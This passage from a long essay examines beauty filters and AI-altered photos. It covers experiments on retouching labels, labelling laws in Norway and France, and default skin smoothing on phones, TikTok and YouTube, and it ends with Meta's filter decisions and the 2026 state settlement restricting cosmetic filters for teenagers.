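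Strong protection is unlikely, because an experiment this large would probably have detected it. If the groups were equal in size, the final scores alone gave about an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of a third of a standard deviation. The chance was probably higher because the women also answered the questions beforehand. A smaller benefit could have gone unnoticed. The paper's other conclusion, that the images harmed body image, is less certain. Every woman saw AI-generated women, so the experiment can't show whether seeing ten landscapes, or just answering the same questions twice, would also have lowered the scores.

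Pfeuffer, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) tested whether more detailed retouching labels help in *Illegally beautiful*. They showed 480 American adults a made-up Instagram advert for skin care. Some saw no label, and others saw a general notice of retouching, a notice naming the retouched area, or one explaining exactly what the editor had done. None of the labels had a significant direct effect on how much people compared their bodies with the influencer's.

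The researchers did find an indirect effect. The label naming the retouched area lowered trust in the brand, people with less trust took a dimmer view of the post's motives and fairness, and people with a dimmer view compared themselves less. Multiplying the three steps gives the size of the whole path:

$$-0.44\times0.59\times0.58\approx-0.15$$

The direct effect in the same model was 0.13 in the opposite direction. It was far from significant, but taken at face value it cancels nearly all of the reduction. As with the slimming filter, the evidence for the later steps is correlational. Pfeuffer and colleagues describe the result as "diminished body comparison", which a reader could easily mistake for a finding that the label worked.

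Labels reliably change what people think of a picture and its maker. McCray, Ağaoğlu and colleagues asked 817 American adults to rate profile pictures, and AI-generated portraits scored higher for quality than professional photographs of the same people. Disclosing that a picture was AI-generated lowered its score. Koskie reports research in which organisations that disclosed their use of AI lost trust, but those exposed by others lost more. A company therefore has a reason not to disclose its use of AI if it expects nobody to find out.

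All these experiments tested labels on other people's pictures. Someone looking at her own altered face might respond differently, since she can compare it with her reflection. Some people may also be better than others at dismissing a flattering image. Psychologists call this ability "protective filtering" and count it as part of a positive body image, but Soman and colleagues found no study of altered self-images that measured positive body image directly. Teaching people to be sceptical helps only a little. *Altered Images* cites a meta-analysis in which the successful school programmes on body image included media literacy, but their effects were small and didn't always last.

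### Informing without protecting

Labels still serve a purpose despite these results. A woman choosing whom to meet from a dating app has an interest in knowing which photographs are edited, whether or not the label makes her feel better about herself. Disclosure is also part of consent. A patient, for example, is entitled to know about a side effect even if knowing doesn't prevent it.

A good label counts against a charge of manipulation because it lets people assess the alteration. But it doesn't make the alteration harmless, so a provider can't use a label to show that it has dealt with the harm.

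A label can even fail to inform viewers. People who saw pictures marked "AI-enhanced" still formed false memories from them, and an article in The Conversation notes that viewers see only the edited version, so they can't judge how unrealistic it is. With a button that shows the original, they would learn much more than from a written label. Women whom a detailed warning might upset could choose not to press it.

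### Laws on retouched advertising

Three countries had made labels compulsory before most of this evidence on AI images existed. Israel was first. Its 2012 law requires labels on photoshopped images and bans models with a body mass index below 18.5, according to *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression*. Unlike a label, the ban could affect which pictures viewers see, because it keeps some from being made.

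France followed on 1 October 2017. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, commercial photographs of models whose figures had been slimmed or thickened had to carry the words "photographie retouchée". A 2023 law on influencers extended labelling to people paid to promote things online. *Ordonnance no 2024-978 du 6 novembre 2024*, in the Journal officiel de la République française, then rewrote it. Influencers must now mark pictures that alter a figure or face as "Images retouchées", and AI-generated faces or figures as "Images virtuelles". Influencers who break the rule can face a year in prison and a €4,500 fine.

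The rewrite also lightened the labelling duty. *Influencer marketing rules brought into line with European law* (Blocman, 2025) links the change to comments from the European Commission. Influencers may now use equivalent wording, and the rule generally doesn't apply to those based elsewhere in the European Economic Area, so a French audience can still see unlabelled pictures from an influencer in Brussels. The Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, lists this part of the law as applied.

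Norway has the most detailed rule, in force since 1 July 2022. The Norwegian Consumer Authority's guideline requires a standard label, covering about 7% of the image, on any advert where the shape, size or skin of a person's body or face has been altered, even if only a single pimple was removed. The rule covers filters as well as Photoshop, and it applies to influencers when they advertise but not to ordinary users' selfies. If the authority suspects retouching, the advertiser has to prove there was none. The authority can also impose financial penalties.

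Compliance looked poor at first. Seven months after the law took effect, Zubi (2023), in *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged*, reported that some brands had started using the label but that it did not appear on influencers' feeds. The influencers might have stopped editing their pictures, or they might have been hiding it. In April 2026 Forbrukerrådet, the Norwegian Consumer Council, documented missing and unclear labels on influencers' advertising and described several of the practices as apparently widespread. Its complaint concerned labels that identify adverts, not labels that disclose retouching, but influencers who don't disclose advertising are unlikely to be careful about disclosing retouching.

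Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of whether any of these laws improved people's body image. Researchers could compare the change in Norway with the change over the same years in a similar country without such a law, such as Denmark:

$$\text{effect}=(\text{Norway}_{\text{after}}-\text{Norway}_{\text{before}})-(\text{Denmark}_{\text{after}}-\text{Denmark}_{\text{before}})$$

This would also capture a benefit that the label experiments miss. Norway wanted to reduce retouching as well as reveal it, and an advertiser who dislikes the label can avoid it by leaving the model's body alone. The law could therefore work by discouraging retouching, even though the labels themselves don't work. But advertisers may respond by hiring models who need no slimming. In Tiggemann, Slater and Smyth's *'Retouch free'*, 224 female students saw fashion pictures that were either unlabelled or labelled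 as unaltered, and the students' body dissatisfaction rose afterwards.

Companies have had to label AI-generated content across the EU since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026). The body-image experiments give little reason to expect these labels to protect anyone's self-image, though they may help people judge whether an event really happened.

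### Viewers and the make-up reply

Viewers of a filtered selfie haven't agreed to the filter, but it would be strange to require their consent. On this view, a filter is just another way of looking one's best, like wearing foundation on a date or finding flattering light for a photograph, and nobody asks the viewer before doing those things.

People don't need permission to present themselves well, and Norwegian law partly reflects this by exempting make-up, styling and lighting from its labelling rule for advertisements. The rule has some odd results, since an advertiser who adds lipstick with software needs the label and one who uses real lipstick doesn't. But the idea behind it is sensible, because with make-up and lighting the camera still records a face that exists. Someone in the room would have seen the real lipstick and the soft light, but not a jaw narrowed by software.

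What viewers are used to also matters. Most adults know roughly what make-up can do and allow for it, but viewers in the detection survey were hardly more likely to say a slimmed face had been altered than an untouched one. If everyone on a dating app started allowing for slimming, people who posted unedited pictures would seem less attractive than they are.

So the reply works for a holiday selfie, where little depends on the exact shape of a chin. It is much weaker when a viewer uses the picture to make a decision and the edit changes what she is judging, as when an advert for wrinkle cream smooths the skin with software. The viewer needs to know about such an edit, even though she doesn't need to consent to it.

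### People edited in someone else's picture

Even if a beauty filter is like make-up, that does not justify editing another person's picture without their consent, just as a woman may not put lipstick on a friend who is asleep.

Koskie describes two public cases. In 2003 the British edition of *GQ* narrowed Kate Winslet's waist on its cover without her consent, and she objected angrily. In 2024 the Australian broadcaster Nine News published an AI-modified photograph of Georgie Purcell, a state politician, that showed her midriff bare when her clothes had covered it in the original. Winslet had agreed to pose for a cover, but agreeing to be photographed doesn't include agreeing to have one's body altered. YouTube put video creators in a similar position when it retouched their videos without announcing it.

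These edits wrong the subject even if she looks better by conventional standards, because she loses control over how she appears and viewers may think she chose the change. Purcell's picture could also have affected how voters saw her. The extreme case is software that undresses people in photographs. *L'UE interdit les outils de « nudification »* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU's new bans include such software.

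Most such editing is more ordinary. Software can find every face in the frame, so a woman who takes a group selfie with a slimming filter may slim her friends as well. One of them may then start comparing herself with an idealised picture she never asked for. She couldn't preview or adjust the edit, and the picture may already be online by the time she sees it. Asking her before posting would take a few seconds. An app could also help by applying the filter only to the face its user selects.

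Some edits to bystanders don't need their permission. Brightening a dark group photo changes nobody's body, and erasing a stranger from the background of a beach picture doesn't mislead viewers about how he looks. He may prefer to be left out. Erasing an uncle from a wedding photo is different, because relatives who see it later may believe he wasn't there.

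## Alterations applied by default and edits a user chooses

A woman who applies a slimming filter to a group selfie decides how her friends will look in it. A phone maker that ships a camera with skin smoothing already on makes a similar decision for millions of people. Owners can usually switch it off if they know about it, but many never will, so the number of altered faces depends heavily on the default setting.

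Some invented figures show how heavily. Suppose 10% of a phone's users like smoothing enough to switch it on, 20% dislike it enough to switch it off, and the other 70% keep whatever the phone came with:

| Factory setting | What users do | Users with altered faces |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 10% switch it on | 10% |
| On | 20% switch it off | 80% |

The users and their tastes are the same in both rows. A company that ships the filter switched on could truthfully report that 80% of its customers use it, but it would learn very little from that figure about what they want. It would have to ask the 70% who never touch the setting. If 20 of those 70 said they wanted smoothing, 30% of all users would want it. Shipping the filter off would then leave 20% of users without one they'd like, and shipping it on would give 50% one they wouldn't choose.

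### Why people keep the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three reasons people stay with a default, the simplest being the effort of changing it. Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. Putting the switch that turns off skin smoothing three menus down creates a milder obstacle of the same kind.

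People also read a default as advice. If the company that built the camera turned smoothing on, it presumably thinks pictures look better that way. People give this advice less weight when they distrust the company, but even trusted advice can feel like criticism when it concerns their face. Google's *Finding Wellbeing in Filters and Selfies* (2020), a guide for app designers, warns that users may infer from a default filter that their appearance needs adjusting. This was among the most common concerns people raised in Google's research.

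Finally, people judge other options against the default, and they usually mind losing something more than they would enjoy gaining it. An employee whose firm enrolled her in a pension sees opting out of it as a loss. Someone whose selfies have been smoothed for a year may likewise feel that switching off the filter makes her skin look worse.

A user who doesn't know that her camera smooths her skin keeps the setting without weighing the effort of changing it or treating it as advice. Experiments on defaults that show people both options may therefore underestimate how likely people are to keep a hidden setting.

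### How strong defaults are

An experiment on organ donation produced figures a little like those in the invented example. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, reports that 82% of participants agreed to donate when that was the default, 42% when the default was not to donate, and 79% when there was no default. So most people were willing to donate, and the default of not donating kept many of them from agreeing. We can see this because some participants were asked without a default, and a phone maker could ask users about smoothing in the same way.

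Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 participants. Each compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. Making an option the default raised its uptake by $d=0.68$, or 0.63 when the researchers allowed for several results coming from the same article. In yes-or-no choices, the average difference was about 27 percentage points.

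The effects varied a great deal. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, two were clearly negative and ten were too uncertain to classify. Defaults affected consumer choices more than environmental ones. A filter setting is probably closer to a consumer choice, but the comparison is loose.

To find out why defaults work, two trained coders rated how much each study's design involved effort, advice or a standard of comparison. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like advice or the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but hardly any of the experiments varied how difficult it was to opt out, so they can't show that making a switch hard to find is harmless.

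### The dispute over publication bias

Null results often go unpublished, so an average of published results can be too high. This problem, called publication bias, has become the main dispute about nudges, including defaults. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies of all kinds of nudge and found an average effect of 0.45, which the team later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults alone was 0.62. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign of publication bias, but the team still concluded that nudging works.

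Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that averages over many models of publication bias. The estimated overall effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that change how options are arranged, including defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43.

The title is too strong for that group. Maier and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 1.12 in favour of no average effect, and they call the evidence on this group undecided. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and a value of 1 would favour neither.

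Another team of critics, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), treated defaults more generously. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, they tried three other corrections and got overall averages between −0.01 and 0.08, but named defaults as an exception. This isn't independent support, because the only evidence they cite for the exception is the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues.

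So a lot depends on whether that meta-analysis has the same problem. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked using trim and fill, a method that looks for gaps in the spread of results and estimates what would fill them. The results suggested that eight studies with *large* effects were missing, and that including them would raise the average to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues suspect that researchers don't bother to publish repeats of a well-known strong effect. They may be right, but trim and fill assumes that results scatter evenly around one average, which is doubtful when the true effects differ this much.

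In September 2026, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* objected to the corrections for publication bias. About 91% of the results in the nudge data are positive. The correcting models assume that true effects follow a bell curve, and a curve centred near zero implies many harmful nudges whose results nobody published. Those studies may exist, but the data would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot.

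This is a good objection, but one of the figures offered with it is less impressive than it looks. Replication Index calculates that, even in a model with an average of zero, the nudges that work have an average effect of 0.44. Any bell curve centred on zero has a positive half, and the average of that half depends only on how spread out the curve is:

$$\text{average of the positive half}\approx0.8\times\text{standard deviation}=0.8\times0.5=0.4$$

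The 0.44 therefore mostly restates that effects vary. It is useful only to someone who can tell beforehand which nudges will work.

Defaults are among the more promising choice architecture interventions. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of defaults in 11 groups of participants, which found a significant effect in ten of them, though the effect size ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. The review also describes a failure, in which fewer people attended a colonoscopy when the clinic sent them an appointment than when they had to book one. Across preregistered nudge studies of all kinds, it reports an average effect size of only 0.23.

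Defaults probably change what many people end up with, but the typical effect may be smaller than 27 percentage points. The 70-point gap in the invented example would be extreme for a choice people can see, but not for a setting they don't know exists.

### Cameras that smooth faces unasked

When Google reconsidered its cameras in 2020, most phones shipped with a smoothing filter for selfies turned on, according to Neowin's *Selfie retouching will be turned off on the Pixel 4a and 5*. Amy Niu, a researcher quoted in the University of Wisconsin's *TikTok Added Beauty Filters to Videos Without Telling Users*, said that the cameras in WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, also applied beauty filters by default.

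In 2018, users found that new iPhones were smoothing their skin in photos through a feature called Smart HDR. According to Koskie, Apple described this as a bug and reversed it. If it was a bug, the smoothing was an honest mistake and Apple was right to fix it.

TikTok's record is harder to excuse. In 2021 some people using the app on Android phones realised it had put a beauty filter on their videos without asking or telling them. Two years later Charlotte Palermino, who runs a beauty business, updated the app and thought her face looked different. The Daily Dot reported that her screen recording showed a retouching filter that smoothed her skin, whitened her teeth and lightened the circles under her eyes.

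Palermino could remove the filter from her default settings, but she objected because she hadn't opted in and because she sells beauty products and makes a point of never using filters in her videos. PetaPixel's *TikToker Notices Something Strange About Her Face in the App’s Camera* (2023) adds that TikTok did not respond to a request for comment. Her complaint shows why an off switch isn't enough, since customers who watched her videos before she noticed the filter could have mistaken its effects for those of her products.

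In *More controls and transparency for your selfies*, Modi (2020) announced that Google's Pixel 4a, 4a (5G) and 5 would ship with face retouching off, and that users who switched it off could expect it to stay off. Google also dropped the word "beautification" and replaced the icon's sparkles with an editing pen, because the word and the sparkles implied that the unedited face was worse. In its guide, Google asks designers to show a visible marker whenever retouching is on and to let users compare altered and unaltered pictures on one screen.

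In April 2026, Google Photos began to offer tools for smoothing skin, removing blemishes and whitening teeth, according to Android Authority's *Google Photos is rolling out its long-awaited face touch-up tools* (2026). The user taps a face, picks a tool and sets its strength. Because the user chooses these edits, they fit Google's 2020 decision, which was about who makes that choice.

### What YouTube did to Shorts

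YouTube's retouching of Shorts in 2025 differed from all these cases because it happened after creators had finished their videos. By June, viewers had begun to remark on oddly neat faces and hair. Android Authority's *Notice a weird beauty filter on Shorts?* (2025) quotes complaints that clips looked "smeary", as if painted over in oils. One creator deliberately filmed on a 1980s camcorder, and the processing removed the look he wanted.

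The musician Rhett Shull's August video about the changes drew more than 500,000 views. His main worry was that his audience would think he was using AI to make his videos. On 20 August Rene Ritchie, YouTube's liaison to creators, replied that the company was experimenting with "traditional machine learning" to remove blur and noise. According to PPC Land (2025), Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, called this a misdirection because machine learning is a kind of AI. He is right about the term, but the distinction matters little to creators whose faces look different in their own videos.

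Ritchie also compared the processing to what phones do to pictures. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* (2025) argues that the two differ because a phone changes an image before the user sees it, whereas YouTube changed videos that creators had already approved. This makes YouTube's conduct worse in one way, since it overrode the creators' decisions. But it also made the changes easier to discover, because a creator can compare the published clip with the file she uploaded, while someone whose camera smooths images automatically may have no unaltered version to check against.

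YouTube has probably delivered the opt-out it promised. Its help page, *Video & audio quality enhancements*, describes a box labelled "Let YouTube enhance visual quality", which creators can untick, but the box may not control the same processing as the 2025 test. The setting applies only to future uploads, and creators can change it only from a computer. Viewers of a channel that opts out may also lose some features, such as a tool that evens out the volume.

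Not everyone affected stayed angry. Rick Beato, who had thought he looked as if he were wearing make-up, later praised YouTube for experimenting. His praise suggests that YouTube could have found willing creators if it had asked, though it doesn't show that he agreed beforehand.

### Image editors that do more than users ask

An AI image editor can make changes the user didn't ask for along with the one they requested. In Marie Claire's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking. At First I Laughed It Off*, the journalist Mischa Anouk Smith writes that her partner asked an AI tool to add a dalmatian to a photograph of her. The tool added the dog, but it also gave her straight white teeth, higher cheekbones, smoother skin and tidier eyebrows. Her partner hadn't noticed the changes to her face.

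This is one person's experience with an unnamed tool, so it can't show how often such changes happen. It is plausible, though, because generative filters have the same weakness. Where a network has to generate detail, it draws on its training pictures, and many published portraits show attractive or retouched people. MIT Technology Review's *How digital beauty filters perpetuate colorism* (2021) reported that automatic enhancement on Instagram and TikTok could also lighten skin almost imperceptibly, but it covered filters, not today's image editors.

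Researchers could easily test whether an AI image editor applies a beauty standard by asking it to change only the background in several hundred portraits of varied people, then measuring each face before and after. Random redrawing errors would make some noses wider and others narrower, so if noses mostly shrank and skin mostly became lighter, the editor would be applying a beauty standard. When a user asks to change only another part of the picture, the software can fix the face fairly simply by copying the original back over the new one.

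Tara Well, a psychologist at Barnard College whom Smith interviewed, thinks such edits could influence people more than ordinary filters do. If a woman keeps seeing a slightly improved face that she takes for her own, her real face may start to look unusual to her. The prediction is reasonable, but Smith cites no experiment to support it.

### No camera is neutral

Camera makers can still reply that no setting is neutral. Even a perfect sensor would leave a problem of geometry.

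The apparent size of an object falls in proportion to its distance. In a close selfie, the tip of the nose might be 30 cm from the lens and the widest part of the cheekbones 39 cm away. Compared with the cheekbones, the nose is therefore too large by a factor of

$$\frac{39}{30}=1.3$$

From further away, the same 9 cm of depth matters much less:

| Distance from lens to nose tip | Enlargement of the nose relative to the cheekbones |
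|---|---|
| 30 cm | 1.30 |
| 60 cm | 1.15 |
| 150 cm | 1.06 |
| 300 cm | 1.03 |

Suppose a phone corrects by default for the way a close-up selfie enlarges the nose, so that the photo shows the proportions a friend would see from 150 cm. The phone has to shrink the tip of the nose by about 18% relative to the cheekbones ($1.06/1.30\approx0.82$). A user might well be annoyed to learn that her phone makes her nose smaller without her permission, even though the change brings the photo closer to what a friend sees.

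One can argue that correcting the proportions in a woman's selfie taken from 30 cm makes the picture less truthful. The uncorrected selfie shows her face as it would look to someone whose eye was where the lens was, while the correction shows a view the camera never had, and one that flatters most people. But hardly anybody looks at her from that close, and people who see the picture don't know how close the camera was, so they will probably conclude that she has a large nose. The corrected picture is therefore more accurate for showing what she looks like to others.

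The correction is an alteration either way, and whether it improves accuracy depends on the viewpoint used for comparison. No picture is neutral, but once the maker has named a viewpoint, anyone can check how closely the result matches it. If matching the friend's view requires shrinking the nose by 18% and the software shrinks it by 25%, the extra reduction is beautification, and it leaves the nose about 8% smaller than the friend would see it.

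A real correction to light, skin or geometry should sometimes make people look worse. Brightening a dim photograph reveals blemishes as well as eyes, and a wide nose should still be wide after the distance correction. If a camera's adjustments almost always flatter, its maker is probably aiming at more than accuracy.

### Is a default worse than a chosen edit?

Two women's selfies could have the same amount of smoothing, one because she chose it and the other because her phone applies it without telling her. If only the consequences for the two women matter, and the pictures affect them equally, the default is no worse than the chosen smoothing. The slimming-filter experiment also suggests that choosing a filter gives limited protection from its effects.

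An edit the user chooses might do more harm than one applied by default. Google's 2026 menu has separate tools for the under-eyes, irises, teeth, eyebrows and lips, so a user who works through it has to inspect her face one part at a time. This is close to the self-monitoring that worries researchers on self-objectification. A user whose camera alters her face without telling her may never think about her under-eyes. Shipping the filter switched off is also a default, and users who would have liked it but never find the switch go without it.

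A woman whose camera alters her face without her knowledge has lost something even if she feels fine. The company made a decision about her face that was hers to make. Unlike a woman who chose a filter, she doesn't know the picture was changed, so she can't allow for the change and may mislead other people by passing the picture on as a true likeness.

Comparing two women also hides how many more people use a filter when it is on by default. In the invented example, 70 of every 100 people have a filter only because of the default, and the maker is responsible for all 70. The default also adds to the pressure on the 20% who opt out.

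On balance, an idealising edit is worse when it is applied by default than when the user chooses it. The default may hurt any one user no more than the chosen edit would, but it takes the decision away from her and reaches many people who never wanted it. The case against defaults is much weaker for corrections that most users would accept if someone explained them. For example, few people want to approve grain reduction every time they take a picture in the dark.

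Telling users about the filter removes the secrecy, which is most of the reason to call the default manipulative, but it may not much change how many people keep the filter on. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a paper from October 2026, reports that people are about as susceptible to a nudge whether or not they know about it, and that their existing preference for the option matters more. A company could avoid this problem by asking owners once, during phone setup, whether they want smoothing, with neither answer preselected. It would then also learn how many people want smoothing, which it can't learn from a default.

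### Evidence on wellbeing

There is very little evidence on whether default filters harm wellbeing more than filters users choose. None of the eight studies that Soman and colleagues reviewed compared the two. The closest evidence comes from Google, which, according to Modi, ran several studies and found that pictures can harm people's wellbeing when they don't know an app has applied a filter. Neither his announcement nor Google's guide includes the size of the effect or the method used to measure it.

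The guide cites Google studies in which 80% of parents were worried about filters and two-thirds of teenagers reported that their peers had bullied them over how they looked in selfies. Neither figure separates filters the teenagers chose from filters that came with the phone.

To test whether smoothing applied by default affects people differently from smoothing they choose, researchers could pair participants at random. One member of each pair would choose a level of smoothing, and the other's camera would apply the same level for a month without telling them. A third group would also get that level, with an on-screen notice but no choice. This would separate the effect of knowing about the smoothing from the effect of choosing it.

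The researchers would have to tell the silent group what was done, and they should measure how people feel afterwards as well as before. Google's guide warns that people who forget or never knew about a filter can be distressed when they see themselves without it, so some of the harm might appear only when the smoothing stops.

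## Restricting filters for teenagers and leaving adults to choose

Even when a camera's filters are off by default, anyone can turn them on, including a 13-year-old. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has argued since 2019 about whether to go further and withhold the strongest filters, first among its executives and later in court. The argument for offering them is that people should decide for themselves how they look in their own pictures, and the argument for withholding them is that they may hurt some users, especially teenage girls.

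### Meta's decision on surgery filters

In 2019 Meta temporarily banned filters that imitated plastic surgery in response to a public backlash, according to a complaint US states later filed, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Behind the Selfie*. Silicon Republic reports the states' claim that in November of that year Margaret Gould, a vice president for product design, proposed to other executives that the company disallow such filters because mental health experts were worried about them. The states say everyone supported the idea until one executive reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had questioned whether the filters "represent real harm".

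In 2020 Zuckerberg received memos about Meta's consultation with independent experts on body dysmorphia and eating disorders, according to Fortune (2023). He was due to discuss the proposed ban at a meeting on 2 April. The complaint alleges that he cancelled the meeting, vetoed the proposal by email on 1 April and asked staff to lift the temporary ban. Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does 'very little'* adds that he dismissed the proposal as paternalistic.

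Meta settled on a compromise, allowing the filters but not making any itself or recommending them to users. In *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?*, Hinchliffe (2026) quotes an employee with two children who told Zuckerberg she would support his decision but said, "I don't think it's the right call."

The compromise is fairly sensible for adults, since they can still choose to use filters, but the company no longer encourages it. It is less clear how much this reduced filter use, because people often discover a filter without any recommendation, by seeing someone else wear it, as Annie Luong did with Bold Glamour.

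Zuckerberg also had a point about the evidence, because the experiments on filters described earlier all came out after 2020. But Meta could have used the temporary ban, which was already in place, to test whether filters cause harm. For example, it could have lifted the ban for a random half of its adult users and asked both halves a few months later how they felt about their looks. No university could run an experiment that size. A company that asks for proof of harm but never looks for it is careless in the sense that matters for manipulation.

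### The trial in Los Angeles

Zuckerberg had to defend the decision before a jury on 18 February 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., had sued Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok over what she called addictive apps. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* (Bansal, 2026) reports that hers was the first of several test cases for about 1,600 plaintiffs. K.G.M. had joined Instagram at nine and often used its beauty filters, which she said contributed to her body dysmorphia.

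Zuckerberg again called removing the filters paternalistic. According to the public radio station WYSU (2026), he said Meta had tried to "let people express themselves the way they want" without recommending the filters. The British survey of Instagram users gives this argument some support when people try on a transformed self, but not when they present an ideal self. A filter that imitates surgery seems closer to presenting an ideal self.

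He also denied that Instagram offers filters that mimic cosmetic surgery, Good Morning America (2026) reported. The states had alleged that such filters were still available in October 2023. These statements could both be true, because Meta has shut down the platform that let outsiders make filters for its apps, according to NPR's *When a teen posts a selfie, how much filter is 'too much'* (2026). Without outside makers, Meta's old compromise of allowing filters that it would not make itself mostly no longer applies.

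The jury awarded K.G.M. $6 million, according to TechYes' *Social media lawsuits meta facebook instagram tiktok* (2026). Her case was mainly about addictive design, so the award doesn't show that the jurors blamed the filters. Thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals and school districts were still under way in late August, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation.

### What the experts told Meta

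Reports of the trial differ on how strongly the experts advised against the filters. Hinchliffe writes that a panel of 18 told Meta that beauty filters *could* have a negative effect on teenage girls. According to WYSU, the experts said that the filters contributed to body-image problems. An opinion article from Fox News (2026) reports that they warned Meta the filters were harmful. It also calls them internal experts, while the earlier account of the states' complaint calls them independent.

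The Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* uses stronger wording, alleging that Meta's experts "overwhelmingly found" that the filters had devastating effects on young women. Experts can judge that a filter could harm girls from what they know about similar images, but finding that it had devastating effects would have required studying girls who used it. A complaint also sets out what one side hopes to prove, so Tennessee had good reason to choose the strongest version. It seems safe to conclude only that Meta's advisers thought the risk to teenage girls was serious and that Zuckerberg knew this when he lifted the ban.

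In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered the evidence of harm in a separate case, which twenty-nine states had brought against Meta in federal court (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). US law protects platforms from many claims about what other people post, and she had already limited the states' claims of unfair design to a few features, including filters that alter people's appearance.

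Meta asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, arguing in part that the states had too little evidence that these features caused harm. She refused, which means only that a jury could reasonably side with the states. Her reasons on this point concern compulsive use of the apps and don't mention body image, so the order is of little help in judging whether the filters hurt girls.

### The August settlement

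The states' trial began on 18 August and ended eight days later, when Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, and stop showing these users how many likes a post has. It will also block them from using "cosmetic procedure" filters.

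Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). It took effect on 27 August, and the rule on filters starts on 27 February 2027. EconoTimes' *Settling States Face Deadline to Define Meta's Teen Cosmetic-Filter Rules* (2026) notes that Meta denied the allegations and that the case ended without a ruling on them. The changes apply only in the participating states. California's list does not include Florida, New Mexico or Texas, so Meta may keep offering the filters to teenagers there.

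The agreement defines a teen user as someone whose stated or predicted age is 13 to 17. Prediction matters because a child can easily enter a false birthday. K.G.M. was nine when she opened her account, and a rule based only on stated ages might not have protected her.

A filter is covered if it meets three conditions:

1. It distorts, sculpts, redefines or idealises the user's face.
2. A person would need cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up to get the same result.
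3. None of the exclusions applies.

The first exclusion covers fantasy, character and animal effects, and the second covers parody and extreme distortion. The third covers make-up effects and skin smoothing that don't alter the structure of the face or meaningfully change skin tone. The first two fit the San Diego survey, which linked body concerns to appearance-improving filters rather than goofy ones. Someone might ask a surgeon for a mouth a quarter larger, but nobody would ask for an extreme distortion such as a mouth three times its normal size.

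The states also promised to send Meta a letter with examples of filters that do and don't meet the definition. It was due on 27 October 2026 and was still pending on 25 October. The states don't appear to have published it since, so for now the public has only the definition to go by.

### Testing the definition

The table applies the three conditions to some likely edits:

| Edit | Would it take surgery or extreme make-up? | Does an exclusion apply? | Blocked for teenagers? |
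|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin smoothing | No | Yes | No |
| Lips a quarter larger | Perhaps, though injections could do it | No | Unclear |
| Slimmer face | Surgery, or sometimes losing weight | No | Unclear |
| Slimmer waist | Surgery, or sometimes losing weight | Not needed, as the edit isn't to the face | No |
| Much lighter skin | Probably extreme make-up | No | Probably |
| Smaller nose from an AI editor | Yes | No | Only if the editor counts as a filter |

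Mia Lerner, a 17-year-old campaigner on body image, told NPR that experimenting with beauty filters contributed to her eating disorder. She welcomes the settlement but worries most about the subtle edits it does not restrict, such as smoothing. She said she can dismiss an obviously artificial picture, but with a slightly edited one "it's a lot easier for me to go down that comparison path."

Her experience fits the theory of self-comparison and the survey in which viewers mostly failed to spot smoothed faces. But no experiment has compared subtle and drastic idealising filters, and a drastic one might do more damage because it makes the picture differ more from the user's real face. The states may have chosen the threshold because it is easier to defend than a ban on smoothing, which would cover most of the filters people use. Meta could fairly ask why teenagers may wear foundation to school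 but not smooth their skin in a selfie.

The definition covers only the face, so it excludes filters that narrow the waist. This is a strange gap in a rule meant to protect girls with eating disorders. Florencia Solari, who designs augmented reality for brands, told NPR that the fashion is moving away from the sculpted "Instagram face" and towards extreme thinness.

Even a filter that slims the face could fall outside the restriction. The second condition is that looking like the picture would require surgery, and Meta could argue that it wouldn't, because some people could get a thinner face by losing weight. Yet that possibility is a reason to worry more about the filter, since the slimming filter in the American experiment made people keener to lose weight.

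Meta has a rule that might fill part of the gap. In 2023 a spokesperson said the company banned filters that "directly promote cosmetic surgery, changes in skin color or extreme weight loss", according to The Hill's *Zuckerberg vetoed teen safety measures, suit alleges*. How much the rule covers depends on the meaning of "directly promote". A filter that draws a surgeon's marker lines on the skin clearly promotes surgery, and Meta bans those. But the rule may not cover a filter that takes two inches off the waist, because it doesn't explicitly promote anything.

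**Skin tone.** A smoothing filter that also lightens the skin isn't covered by the third exclusion, but Meta has to block it only if the result would otherwise take surgery or extreme make-up. Lightening someone's skin by several shades probably would. A slight lightening probably wouldn't, so a teenager could use a filter that makes everyone a little paler.

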